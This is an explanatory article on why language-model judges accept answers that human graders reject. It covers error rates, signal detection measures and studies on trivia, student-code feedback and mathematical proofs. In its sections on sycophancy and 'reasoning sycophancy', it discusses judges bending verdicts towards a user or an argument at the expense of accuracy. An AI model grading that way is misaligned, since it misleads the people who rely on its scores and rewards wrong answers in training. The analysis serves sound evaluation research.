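# Why language-model judges accept answers that human graders reject

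## How a language-model judge errs and how the direction is measured

A language-model judge is a large language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, prompted to grade an answer, usually one written by another language model. Researchers and companies use judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because many questions have no single right wording that a simple program could match against a key. Judges make mistakes, as human graders do, and in many studies they mostly err by passing answers that a person would fail. It is hard to tell from a judge's results whether it errs more in one direction, and by how much, because the most common measures change with the mix of correct and wrong answers in the test.

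*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) described the main formats for a language-model judge, which can compare two answers, score one answer alone, or grade with a known solution in view. In comparisons where neither side declared a tie, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time, slightly more than the 81% agreement among the experts. But on a small set of maths problems, GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct in 14 of 20 trials. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,334 conference papers on text generation. Fewer than 1% of the papers from before 2023 used language-model judges. In 2025, 46% used them and 43% used human evaluation, but only 16% reported checking the judge against people.

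### What a judge receives and returns

The judge receives a prompt containing the question, the answer and an instruction to grade it, and returns a verdict. The prompt may also contain a reference answer, which is known to be correct, or a rubric, which lists criteria or score levels. In the grading task from *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), the judge saw a question, a model's answer and the verified answer, and returned "correct" or "incorrect". In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the judges saw an image, a question about it and an answer, but no reference answer. They chose among four labels from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct", and Cai and colleagues split the scale in the middle to turn each label into an accept or a reject. Any graded score can be converted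 to a binary verdict in this way.

A judge makes a lenient error when it accepts an answer that is labelled wrong. In an example from *Eval-Pair Matrix* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026), the question asks how Caitlin Clark's debut affected attendance in the WNBA, the American women's basketball league, in 2024. The source passage reports a 48% jump. Selvam and Ghosh had a model change the figure to 35% in a copy of the passage, and another model, which saw only the altered copy, answered that attendance rose 35%. The judge gets the question, that answer and the original passage, and commits a lenient error if it passes the answer.

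The effect of such an error depends on how the verdict is used. On a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, the reported score is often the share of answers that the judge accepted, so lenient errors raise it. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, a paper from Meta, point out that rates measured this way feed into decisions about releasing a model. Developers also use models to filter data. Cai and colleagues, for example, dropped every question that GPT-5.4 got wrong or flagged as ambiguous or mislabelled. When a judge filters answers for a training set, a lenient error leaves a wrong answer in. In reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, the verdict can be the reward, so a lenient error rewards the model for a wrong answer.

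### Four outcomes and two error rates

With a human label (or an answer key) on one side and the judge's verdict on the other, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Label: correct | right acceptance | harsh error |
| Label: wrong | lenient error | right rejection |

The false-acceptance rate is the number of lenient errors divided by the number of wrong answers. The false-rejection rate is the number of harsh errors divided by the number of correct answers. Because each rate has its own denominator, adding more wrong answers of the same sort to a test does not by itself change either rate. Papers often report the complements. The true negative rate, or specificity, is one minus the false-acceptance rate, and the true positive rate is one minus the false-rejection rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues,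 2026) calls the true positive rate "sensitivity", as medical statisticians do. In signal detection theory, "sensitivity" means how well a judge separates correct from wrong answers, which is the more useful meaning here.

These names assume that "positive" means "accepted", but in many papers it means "rejected". In Selvam and Ghosh's study, the judge looks for factual errors, so a positive means that it flagged one. An unflagged answer that repeats the planted falsehood is therefore a false negative in their tables. The judges missed the falsehood in 187 of 1,212 verdicts on answers that followed the altered passage, and all 187 are lenient errors.

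Collot and colleagues give a safety example in which "positive" means that a response breaks a policy. Two judges grade the same 1,000 responses, of which 83 are violations. Judge A misses 20 violations and Judge B misses 36, but Judge B has the higher accuracy, 90% against 85%, because it flags fewer harmless responses. Judge B is the more lenient of the two, but a reader who saw only its low false-positive rate and took "positive" to mean "accepted" would conclude that it was the stricter one.

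Both rates also depend on who decides that an answer is wrong. Lee and colleagues take human judgement as the truth and assume that the humans have settled their disagreements beforehand. That is sometimes a bad assumption. Human reviewers checked 25 of the apparent false alarms in Selvam and Ghosh's data, which had been counted as harsh errors, and confirmed none of them. Some of the answers had avoided the planted falsehood but contained another error, some had the wrong label, and others were unclear.

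Vaugrante and Hagendorff's data can have the opposite problem. They tested 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort on 600 answers, and used the majority verdict as the label for the 553 answers on which at least 90% of the combinations agreed. A wrong answer that nearly every judge accepted would therefore be labeled correct, and the lenient errors would not be counted. Such cases may be rare because the judges were given the verified answer, but the method cannot detect them.

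### How the errors move a score

The base rate is the share of answers that are actually correct. The judge's pass rate includes both the correct and the wrong answers it accepts.

judge's pass rate = base rate × (1 − false-rejection rate) + (1 − base rate) × false-acceptance rate

Subtracting the base rate, which is the true pass rate, gives the inflation of the score:

judge's pass rate − true pass rate = (1 − base rate) × false-acceptance rate − base rate × false-rejection rate

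The right-hand side is the lenient errors minus the harsh errors, each as a share of all answers. Because the two kinds of error offset each other, a judge can grade many individual answers wrongly and its average score can still be close to the true average.

The example used here, the lenient judge, accepts 96% of correct answers and 75% of wrong ones. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found roughly these rates in *Beyond Consensus* for models grading feedback on students' programs, where about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. They named the combination of high acceptance of valid outputs and poor rejection of invalid ones "agreeableness bias", a term that describes the pattern without explaining its cause.

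At a base rate of 92.5%, a set of 1,000 answers holds 925 correct ones and 75 wrong ones. The lenient judge accepts 888 of the correct answers and rejects about 19 of the wrong ones, so it agrees with the human graders on about 907 answers, or 91%. It also accepts about 56 wrong answers, and it reports a score of 94.4% when the true score is 92.5%. Although the score is off by only about 2 points, a judge that accepted every answer would agree with the human graders more often, 92.5% of the time.

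The same judge looks very different on other sets.

| Base rate | Score the judge reports | Inflation (points) | Agreement with labels | Lenient errors per 1,000 | Harsh errors per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 95.6% | −2.4 | 94.6% | 15 | 39 |
| 92.5% | 94.4% | +1.9 | 90.7% | 56 | 37 |
| 50% | 85.5% | +35.5 | 60.5% | 375 | 20 |
| 20% | 79.2% | +59.2 | 39.2% | 600 | 8 |

The judge is the same in every row, but it inflates the score by 35.5 points at a base rate of 50% and understates it at 98%. The direction changes where the two kinds of error cancel out, at a base rate equal to the false-acceptance rate divided by the sum of both error rates. For the lenient judge, that is about 95%. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge with a false-acceptance rate of 30% and a false-rejection rate of 10%, which overstates scores when true accuracy is below 75% and understates them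 when it is above.

Judge errors also distort comparisons between models. If the judge has the same error rates on two models, the difference it reports is the true difference in accuracy times a multiplier, which equals the judge's true positive rate minus its false-acceptance rate. Collot and colleagues identify this multiplier as Youden's J, a statistic from diagnostic testing. For the lenient judge it is 0.96 − 0.75 = 0.21, so a real gap of 10 points shows up as about 2 points. Sampling noise can easily hide a gap that small, and a team choosing between the models might conclude that they are equally accurate. Someone who knows both error rates can solve the equation for the true score.

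### Why a count of errors does not show leniency

Suppose an even-handed judge accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. On a hard test with 1,000 answers, of which only 200 are correct, it accepts 80 wrong answers and rejects 20 correct ones. It makes four lenient errors for every harsh one and reports a score of 26% instead of 20%. Someone who looked only at the list of mistakes, or only at the inflated score, would conclude that the judge is strongly lenient, even though its two error rates are equal. On an easy test with 80% correct answers, the same judge makes four harsh errors for every lenient one.

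Researchers tend to study judges on hard questions, which models often get wrong, so almost any imperfect judge will make more lenient errors than harsh ones. But on the set in the table above where 98% of answers are correct, even the lenient judge makes more than twice as many harsh errors as lenient ones.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff measure leniency as the share of a judge's errors that are false positives, meaning wrong answers the judge accepted. They report 81.3% for judges given the shortest prompt. That figure alone does not show that the judges lean toward accepting answers, because a judge equally likely to err on correct and wrong answers would produce it on any set where 81.3% of the answers were wrong. Comparing judges on the same items is safer because the share of wrong answers is then fixed. On the 124 items where the judges nearly all agreed, every error GPT-5.5 made was rejecting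 a correct answer, and every error Gemini 3.7 Flash made was accepting a wrong one. Accuracy gave almost no indication of this difference, since it averaged 96.5% over all 60 combinations and never fell below 92.7%.

### Sensitivity and threshold

The two error rates are enough to correct a score, but they mix two properties of a judge that need different remedies. A judge may pass wrong answers because it cannot tell them from correct ones, or because it accepts answers on little evidence even though it can tell them apart fairly well. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception under uncertainty, separates these two properties.

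The theory supposes that each answer gives the judge some amount of evidence that it is correct. The amounts for correct answers scatter around a higher average and those for wrong answers around a lower one, and the two spreads overlap. The judge accepts whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in units of their spread. The threshold, written c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the averages. With "correct" as the signal, H as the share of correct answers accepted and F as the false-acceptance rate,

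d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A c of zero is neutral, a negative c means the judge accepts readily, and a positive c means it is strict.

For the lenient judge, z(0.96) is 1.75 and z(0.75) is 0.67, so d′ is about 1.08 and c is about −1.21. For the even-handed judge, d′ is 2.56 and c is 0. The lenient judge thus separates correct from wrong answers poorly and accepts answers on little evidence.

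If the judge's threshold c were moved to zero and d′ stayed the same, it would accept about 70% of correct answers and about 30% of wrong ones. Its false-acceptance rate would fall by more than half, but its agreement with human graders on the set with 92.5% correct answers would drop from 91% to 70%. When nearly every answer is correct, plain agreement favours a low threshold. With the same d′, the value of c that maximises agreement at this base rate is lower still, about −2.3, and would lead the judge to accept practically everything. A negative c therefore does not necessarily mean that something has gone wrong inside the judge, since the same threshold can be sensible for one set of answers and harmful on another.

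Cai and colleagues tested 14 judges on answers about images, first with the answer alone and then with an ordinary, plausible-sounding justification added. With the justification, the judges rejected an average of 29.7% of wrong answers, down from 42.4%, and 12.6% of correct answers, down from 23.3%. The mean threshold dropped by 0.39 with no clear change in mean sensitivity, so the judges accepted both correct and wrong answers more readily. Overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points because the additional correct answers they accepted nearly offset the additional wrong ones.

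In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, a study of when models decide to call a software tool, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) warn that a threshold estimated from yes-or-no labels is relative to the particular test and does not carry over to another. This applies to c because its zero is the midpoint between the averages for correct and wrong answers, which depends on the answers used. If correct answers centre on +1 and wrong ones on −1, and the judge accepts anything above 0, then c is 0. If the wrong answers are subtler and centre on +0.5, the judge accepts 69% of them instead of 16%, and c falls to −0.75, even though the judge's cut-off has not changed. A negative c can therefore reflect persuasive wrong answers as much as a lenient judge. Thresholds are best compared on one fixed set of answers, as Cai and colleagues did.

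The formulas also assume that the evidence has the same spread for correct answers as for wrong ones. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested this assumption on three small models, using the probability each model gave its own answer as the evidence. The assumption failed in all 42 conditions. Those models were answering questions rather than grading, so the result may not apply to judges. If it does, a change in threshold alone would shift the computed d′ somewhat, so small differences in d′ between judges would mean little.

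### What sycophancy means

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or please the person it is talking to at the expense of accuracy. It is an obvious possible explanation for why a judge might accept answers too readily. In its history of the term, *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) draws on Cotra's 2021 description of sycophants who want to make people happy in the short term whatever the later consequences, and on the observation by Perez and colleagues in 2022 that models repeat back a user's preferred answers. The usual definition today comes from Sharma and colleagues. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) summarizes it as a model bending its answer towards what the user believes, or seems to believe, even when the belief is false or makes no sense.

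Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose a test for sycophancy with three conditions. The user gives a cue, such as a belief, a preference or a view of themselves. The model's response shifts towards that cue. The shift makes the response less grounded in evidence, for instance because it leaves out a needed correction. All three must hold, so warmth or agreement alone does not count, and neither does a change of mind in response to new evidence.

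A judge's lenient error does not automatically meet these conditions. A bare grading prompt contains no opinion about the answer, and the person who asks for the grade is usually not its author. Handing over an answer may imply some belief in it, but counting that as a cue stretches the idea a long way. A statement in the prompt that the user wrote the solution and is confident in it is a clearer cue. Two error rates are enough to establish agreeableness bias, but establishing sycophancy requires comparing verdicts on the same answer with and without the cue.

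## Human-labelled tests on trivia answers and programming feedback

A judge's error rates depend on who labels the answers, so in *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) chose a task on which people rarely disagree. They had nine models answer 400 questions from TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions with lists of accepted short answers. Three people graded 1,200 of the answers, and on average each matched the majority verdict 98.5% of the time. One person then graded each of the remaining answers.

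Thirteen judges marked the same 3,600 answers. Two were simple string-matching programs, and eleven were language models ranging from Gemma 2B, a small model from Google, to GPT-4 Turbo. Each language model received the question, the reference answers and the answer to be marked, and replied "correct" or "incorrect".

The human graders passed 69.8% of the answers. Ten of the eleven language-model judges passed more than that, and Llama-2 7B passed 85.0%. The exception was GPT-4 Turbo, at 68.6%. Agreement rates obscured much of this leniency. Llama-3 8B agreed with the human grades more than 80% of the time, but its pass rate was 13 percentage points too high. A lenient judge can still rank models well. Mistral 7B's pass rate was 10 points too high, but its ranking of the nine models had a correlation of 0.98 with the human ranking.

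### A judge that either grades or guesses

Thakur and colleagues describe this leniency with a simple model. With probability P_c, the judge applies the criteria and returns the right verdict. Otherwise it guesses, and marks the answer "correct" with probability P_+, whatever the answer is.

true positive rate = P_c + (1 − P_c) × P_+

false-acceptance rate = (1 − P_c) × P_+

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves P_c, which is therefore the same quantity as Youden's J. And because 1 − P_c is the sum of the two error rates,

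P_+ = false-acceptance rate ÷ (false-acceptance rate + false-rejection rate)

A P_+ of 0.5 means that the two error rates are equal, and a value near 1 means that the judge accepts some wrong answers but almost never rejects a correct one. P_+ is also the base rate at which the two kinds of error cancel out, so the formula for score inflation becomes

inflation = (1 − P_c) × (P_+ − base rate)

This lets readers check the published estimates against the published scores. The table uses the human pass rate of 69.8% as the base rate.

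| Judge | P_c | P_+ | Inflation implied (points) | Inflation observed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 0.87 | 0.90 | +2.6 | +2.7 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.88 | 0.82 | +1.5 | +1.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.69 | −0.1 | −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.77 | 0.82 | +2.8 | +2.7 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.74 | 0.87 | +4.5 | +4.6 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.66 | 0.99 | +9.9 | +9.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.70 | 0.87 | +5.2 | +10.1 |
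| JudgeLM 7B | 0.68 | 0.19 | −16.2 | +4.8 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.63 | 0.74 | +1.6 | +13.3 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.63 | 0.75 | +1.9 | +15.2 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.38 | 0.87 | +10.7 | +2.1 |

P_+ is above 0.5 for every judge except JudgeLM 7B, a model trained specifically for judging. The first six estimates fit the scores to within about a point, but the last five miss by 5 to 21 points and are unreliable. JudgeLM's P_+ of 0.19 would make it very strict, yet it passed more answers than the human graders did. A value of about 0.85 would fit its scores.

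Thakur and colleagues state in a figure caption that the judges closest to humans tend to make more harsh errors than lenient ones. The scores support this only for GPT-4 Turbo, which made 42 more harsh errors than lenient ones over the 3,600 answers. Llama-3.1 70B made 51 more lenient errors than harsh ones, and Llama-3 70B made 96 more. Even GPT-4 Turbo probably has a higher error rate on wrong answers than on correct ones. Its estimates imply that it accepted about 9% of wrong answers and rejected about 4% of correct ones, but it judged more than twice as many correct answers as wrong ones, so it had more chances to make harsh errors. Its P_+ would have to be lowered to about 0.6 to fit its scores, which is still on the lenient side.

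A good fit to the guessing model is no evidence that a judge guesses, because the model only rewrites two error rates as two other numbers, P_c and P_+, which exist for any judge that does better than chance. Real guessing would not depend on the type of mistake, but the judges' rejection rates did. When Thakur and colleagues sorted one language model's wrong answers by type, GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98.3% of those that named the wrong person or thing but only 33.9% of those that were under-specified. An under-specified answer to a question asking for the five Tudor monarchs, for example, gives "Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth" without their numbers. Llama-3 70B rejected 96.6% and 23.3% of the two types, respectively.

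The human graders were told to fail under-specified answers, but the judges' standard prompt, as printed in the appendix, does not include that rule. Some of the lenient errors may therefore come from this difference in standards. The difference can't be the whole explanation, because longer prompts with the rule brought the best judges only slightly closer to the human grades. It also doesn't explain why some judges, notably Llama-2 70B, often accepted the single word "Sure" as the answer to a trivia question. Thakur and colleagues suggest that a judge given an irrelevant answer may grade one of the reference answers instead.

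### Feedback on students' programs

Jain and colleagues, whose error rates are the basis for the lenient judge described earlier, tested models on a much harder grading task. They took 366 faulty Python programs that high-school students had written for 69 assignments, and had 14 models correct each program and write feedback on specific lines. Each model then judged the feedback from all 14, including its own. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models: GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen Coder Plus and DeepSeek V2.5. The GPT-4 labels came from an earlier dataset, and labelling the other five sets took about 200 hours.

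The labelled set has 5,973 pieces of feedback, of which 453, or about 7.5%, are invalid. In 362 cases the suggestion is wrong, and in the other 91 the feedback refers to code that the student never wrote. The task has no reference answer because many different comments could help the same student. The judge sees the assignment, the student's program, the test results, and the corrected program and feedback from the model under review. To reject a comment, the judge has to find the fault in the program and notice that the comment gets it wrong.

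Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback and rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. With 453 invalid items, the sampling error on that rejection rate is about ±4 points, so chance can't explain the gap between the two rates. All 14 judges missed the same 26% of the invalid items. If each judge had independently missed three-quarters of them, all 14 would have missed the same item less than 2% of the time. The judges evidently tend to miss the same items, which is more evidence that they weren't guessing.

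Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception, rejecting more of the invalid feedback (53.5%) and accepting less of the valid feedback (83.8%) than any other judge. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, the project's web page, applies the 96% and 25% figures to all 14 judges, but they don't fit Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because so much of the feedback was valid, roughly four out of five comments that Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected were valid, and its verdicts would produce a score of about 81% when the true score was about 92%. The largest error any judge made in scoring a model was also an underestimate, with Qwen Coder Plus scored at 75.2% instead of the 92.8% given by the human labels.

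Some of these harsh errors may come from the definition of "valid". The experts counted as valid both suggestions for improving the code's quality and redundant comments, such as explanations of what the code does. Together these make up about 16% of the valid items. But the prompt's criterion was whether each comment "accurately addresses the mistake", and a judge applying it literally might reject both kinds. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 16.2% of the valid items, but the published results do not show whether these were the same comments.

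The study has other weaknesses. About 9.7% of the verdicts were unusable, for instance because the judge garbled the comment it was grading or made up a label such as "partially valid". Repairs cut this to 3.5%. The judges' prompt contained a worked example that may have encouraged acceptance, since the one comment printed from it is labelled "valid". All of the data comes from a single domain, and Jain and colleagues leave other domains to future work. They propose two remedies, a veto by a minority of judges and a regression that corrects the scores.

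### Comparing the two studies

P_c and P_+ put both studies on the same scale. The lenient judge represents a typical judge in the feedback study. Its P_c is 0.21, the value calculated earlier as Youden's J, and its P_+ is 0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 0.04) = 0.95. The table adds d′ and c from signal detection theory. The trivia judges' error rates are calculated from their published P_c and P_+.

| Judge and task | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | P_c | P_+ | d′ | c |
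|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, trivia | 96% | 9% | 0.87 | 0.69 | 3.1 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3 70B, trivia | 99% | 12% | 0.87 | 0.90 | 3.4 | −0.5 |
| Typical judge, feedback | 96% | 75% | 0.21 | 0.95 | 1.1 | −1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, feedback | 84% | 47% | 0.37 | 0.74 | 1.1 | −0.4 |

Llama-3 70B and the typical feedback judge have nearly the same P_+ but very different P_c values. On this reading, the feedback judges were uncertain far more often, but not much more inclined to accept an answer when uncertain. This is plausible because a trivia judge that sees the reference answers mostly has to compare two short strings, while a feedback judge has to debug a program. The two studies also used different judges and prompts, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from the missing reference answer.

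The two ways of describing a judge lead to different conclusions about Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its P_c is well above the typical judge's, which suggests that it was better at spotting bad feedback. But its d′ is the same as the typical judge's. According to signal detection theory, it was only as good as the typical judge at telling good feedback from bad, but required more evidence before accepting. Determining which description is right would take each judge's error rates at several thresholds, not just one pair. A researcher could get these by asking the judge for a confidence rating instead of a yes or no.

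### Small judges that see the answer key

*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small open models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, as judges of answers to maths, science and general-reasoning questions. Two models, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-8B, supplied the answers, and each judge marked about 64,800 of them using the answer key. A program, rather than people, produced the labels by comparing each final answer with the key. The three best judges were Phi-4, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, each limited to a one-word verdict. In 60% to 65% of their errors, they accepted a wrong answer.

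Such a share is informative only when compared with the share of wrong answers in the test. Qwen2.5-32B averaged 82% correct over the eight benchmarks, and Llama-3.1-8B averaged 63%. Weighted by the number of questions in each benchmark, about 68% of all the answers were correct, so a judge equally likely to misjudge right and wrong answers would have made only about 32% of its errors by accepting wrong ones. Phi-4 made errors on 10.45% of the answers, which works out to a false-acceptance rate of about 21% and a false-rejection rate of about 6%. Its P_+ is then about 0.78, close to the values for the better trivia judges. The base rate therefore does not explain the leniency, and it makes the leniency look smaller than it is.

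The labels are a more serious concern. About 60% of Phi-4's errors came from one benchmark, HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible of four continuations of a short passage. The strongest judges all scored between 79% and 80% on it, whether they answered in one word or reasoned at length. Laddha and colleagues attribute the low scores to the common sense HellaSwag requires. But a judge with the answer key only needs to check whether the model chose the right letter, and it would be odd for several judges to fail at this equally often. The judges may all make the same mistakes, or the labelling program may sometimes have extracted the wrong letter from an answer, so that judges who read it correctly were marked wrong. Without human labels for a sample of the HellaSwag answers, the figure of 60% to 65% is weak evidence that judges are lenient.

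Letting a judge reason before its verdict sometimes made it less accurate. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on GSM-Plus, a set of altered grade-school maths problems, fell from 96.0% to 85.5% when it could reason first. The new errors were concentrated on solutions with partly correct reasoning and a wrong final answer. Laddha and colleagues call this "reasoning sycophancy", because the judge follows the student's argument when it should check the answer. But it isn't clearly sycophancy by the three-part test of Li, Barry and colleagues, because the prompt expressed no opinion about the solution and a plausible argument could also mislead a judge with no tendency to please.

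### Newer judges on short answers

Several tests from 2026 found mostly harsh errors. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to grade answers to questions from TriviaQA and a similar dataset, Natural Questions. The judge saw the reference answers, while the human annotators saw only the question and the answer and looked up the facts themselves. On 384 labelled answers, weighted to represent a larger sample, the judge accepted 2.7% of wrong answers and rejected 19.8% of correct ones, giving a P_+ of 0.12.

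The harsh errors occur mainly because the reference lists are incomplete. Feng and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the answers labelled incorrect in the dataset are in fact correct. A judge that relies on the list rejects these correct answers. In the 2024 trivia study, the human graders also passed an answer only if it matched a reference, so the same rejection would have counted as right. Whether such a rejection counts as an error therefore depends on whether the labels follow the facts or the list. As a cross-check, Feng and colleagues ran GPT-6.1 Terra, which declined to score 8% to 13% of the answers under the ordinary judging prompts. Error rates that leave out such cases may make a judge look more decisive than it is.

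Legal questions gave a similar result. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of the authors graded GPT-4o's answers with access to the official answers, then compared their grades with a language-model judge's. The judge accepted about 3% of the wrong answers and rejected 15% of the correct ones. Some of the answers it rejected were consistent with the facts but under-specified. On trivia, the answers GPT-4 Turbo wrongly accepted were most often under-specified too, but the human graders there had a rule to fail such answers. A judge can therefore seem strict or lenient depending on how the human graders treat incomplete answers.

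*LazyMem* (2026), a study of memory systems for AI agents, reports the most one-sided result. Human reviewers checked 3,768 verdicts on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long past conversations, and overturned 294, all but one because the judge had been too harsh. On a second memory benchmark, LongMemEval, they found roughly equal numbers of harsh and lenient errors, so the direction of a judge's errors can differ between tests in the same study.

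A judge that has the answer key has little room to be too lenient or too strict when the answer is a whole number. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) compared GPT-5's verdicts on exam questions with those of a fixed rule for matching numbers. The two disagreed on 483 of 70,431 answers, and GPT-5 was more lenient in 351 of those cases. The paper concludes that the judge has no systematic tendency to accept or reject. The counts alone don't establish that, but the two agreed on 99.3% of answers, so any bias could hardly affect a score.

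A judge without an answer key again gave higher grades than people did. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) tested a chatbot, built on the small model Llama 3.2 3B, that answers students' questions about university policy. GPT-5.4 graded the answers from 0 to 2, using the policy text that the chatbot had retrieved and three graded examples. Its average grade for correctness was 1.44, compared with 1.24 from the human raters, a gap of 10% of the scale. The gap was only 0.035 points for whether the answers were grounded in the retrieved text, which the judge could check directly. These averages can't be converted into error rates, and GPT-5.4's agreement with the raters on correctness was barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.14, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). It may therefore have disagreed with them about which answers were correct, as well as grading more generously.

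## Mathematicians' grades compared with judges' grades on proofs

Proofs are harder to grade than trivia answers because the judge has to check that each step of an argument, often a page or more long, follows from earlier steps. Checking the conclusion helps little, because the problem usually states it ("prove that ..."). One false step can invalidate everything that depends on it, even if the rest of the proof reads well.

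*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes how OpenAI's o3 tried to find every strictly increasing function g that takes all real values and satisfies g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x. The model tried functions of the form ax + b, found g(x) = 5x and gave it as the only solution. The answer is correct, but o3 did not rule out functions of other forms, so the proof would earn few or no points in a competition. A judge that compared only the final answer with a key would accept the solution.

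*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,062 proofs of competition problems, written by six models and graded by 13 people who had all competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the last stages of selection for it. Only 114 of the more than 1,700 wrong proofs included a statement that the model could not solve the problem. When two graders marked the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time, which implies that each errs on about 5% of proofs if their mistakes are independent.

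### University mathematics

Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) compared judges with mathematicians on harder material in *QEDBENCH*. They reworded 272 problems in ten fields from textbooks and graduate exams and had five models attempt each one, producing about 1,360 proofs. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro and o3-deep-research, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Forty-eight experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics or theoretical computer science spent more than 1,000 hours grading the proofs. Two experts graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements.

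The experts used a scale of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 1, with 0.9 or more counting as a pass. A proof that leaves a small point unexplained gets 0.9, while a proof with one small, isolated mistake gets 0.75 and fails.

Seven judges graded the same proofs on the same scale. Each received the proof and a rubric for the problem, and had to give a score before writing any justification. GPT-5.2 Pro drafted the rubrics, Gemini 3.0 Pro checked them, and the experts revised them to match their own standards.

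The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2%, GPT-5.2 Pro 74.1% and Llama 4 Maverick 90.2%. Of the proofs that the experts failed, GPT-5.2 Pro accepted 38.0% and Llama 4 Maverick accepted 74.8%. These figures are enough to recover GPT-5.2 Pro's false-rejection rate from the formula for score inflation:

0.741 − 0.677 = 0.323 × 0.380 − 0.677 × false-rejection rate

The result is about 9%. The same calculation gives 2.5% for Llama 4 Maverick and 12.2% for DeepSeek-V3. The latter is close to the published 12.3%, so the figures are consistent.

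The table adds the results under a second, stricter rubric that forbids advanced theorems unless the proof derives them.

| Judge | Rubric | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | standard | 38.0% | 8.7% | 1.67 | −0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | stricter | 34.4% | 11.0% | 1.63 | −0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | standard | 39.6% | 12.3% | 1.42 | −0.45 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | stricter | 35.1% | 16.1% | 1.37 | −0.30 |
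| Llama 4 Maverick | standard | 74.8% | 2.5% | 1.30 | −1.32 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | stricter | 72.1% | 3.4% | 1.24 | −1.21 |

DeepSeek-V3 was more than three times as likely to accept a wrong proof as to reject a correct one, and its c is negative, so its threshold is lenient too. Gonzalez and colleagues call it the strictest judge because it rejected the largest share of correct proofs, but it also accepted slightly more wrong proofs than GPT-5.2 Pro did. Its pass rate was the closest to the experts' only because it rejected more correct proofs, which offset more of the wrong proofs it accepted. The other four judges were also lenient. Under the stricter rubric, all seven accepted between 34% and 72% of wrong proofs and rejected between 3% and 16% of correct ones.

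Mistakes by the experts could explain some of the gap. If each of their pass or fail labels had a 5% chance of being wrong, a perfect judge would appear to accept about 11% of wrong proofs and reject only 2% of correct ones. The acceptance figure is higher because most of the proofs are correct, so correct proofs mislabelled as wrong make up a sizeable share of the few labelled wrong. But 11% is still far below 38%, and second opinions should have kept the experts' error rate under 5%.

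The pass mark also affects which disagreements count as lenient errors. A judge that gives 0.9 to a proof that the experts gave 0.75 makes a lenient error, even though they disagree only about whether a flaw is an omission or a small mistake. GPT-5.2 Pro's average score was only 0.035 above the experts' average of 0.795, so much of its leniency may involve proofs close to the pass mark. But judges also gave 0.9 to some proofs that the experts gave zero, including purported proofs of a false statement in abstract algebra.

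### Differences between fields

The abstract of *QEDBENCH* lists score inflation of "up to" 0.18 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.30 for Qwen 2.5 Max and 0.36 for Llama 4 Maverick. The last two figures are for combinatorics alone. Over all fields, Qwen 2.5 Max's average score was 0.083 too high and Llama 4 Maverick's was 0.106 too high.

In complex analysis, some judges graded proofs more harshly than the experts did. DeepSeek-V3 scored them 0.14 lower, and Grok 4 0.15 lower. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that the experts accept familiar steps without a derivation, whereas judges mark them down. They also suggest that in combinatorics, judges reward arguments that look rigorous.

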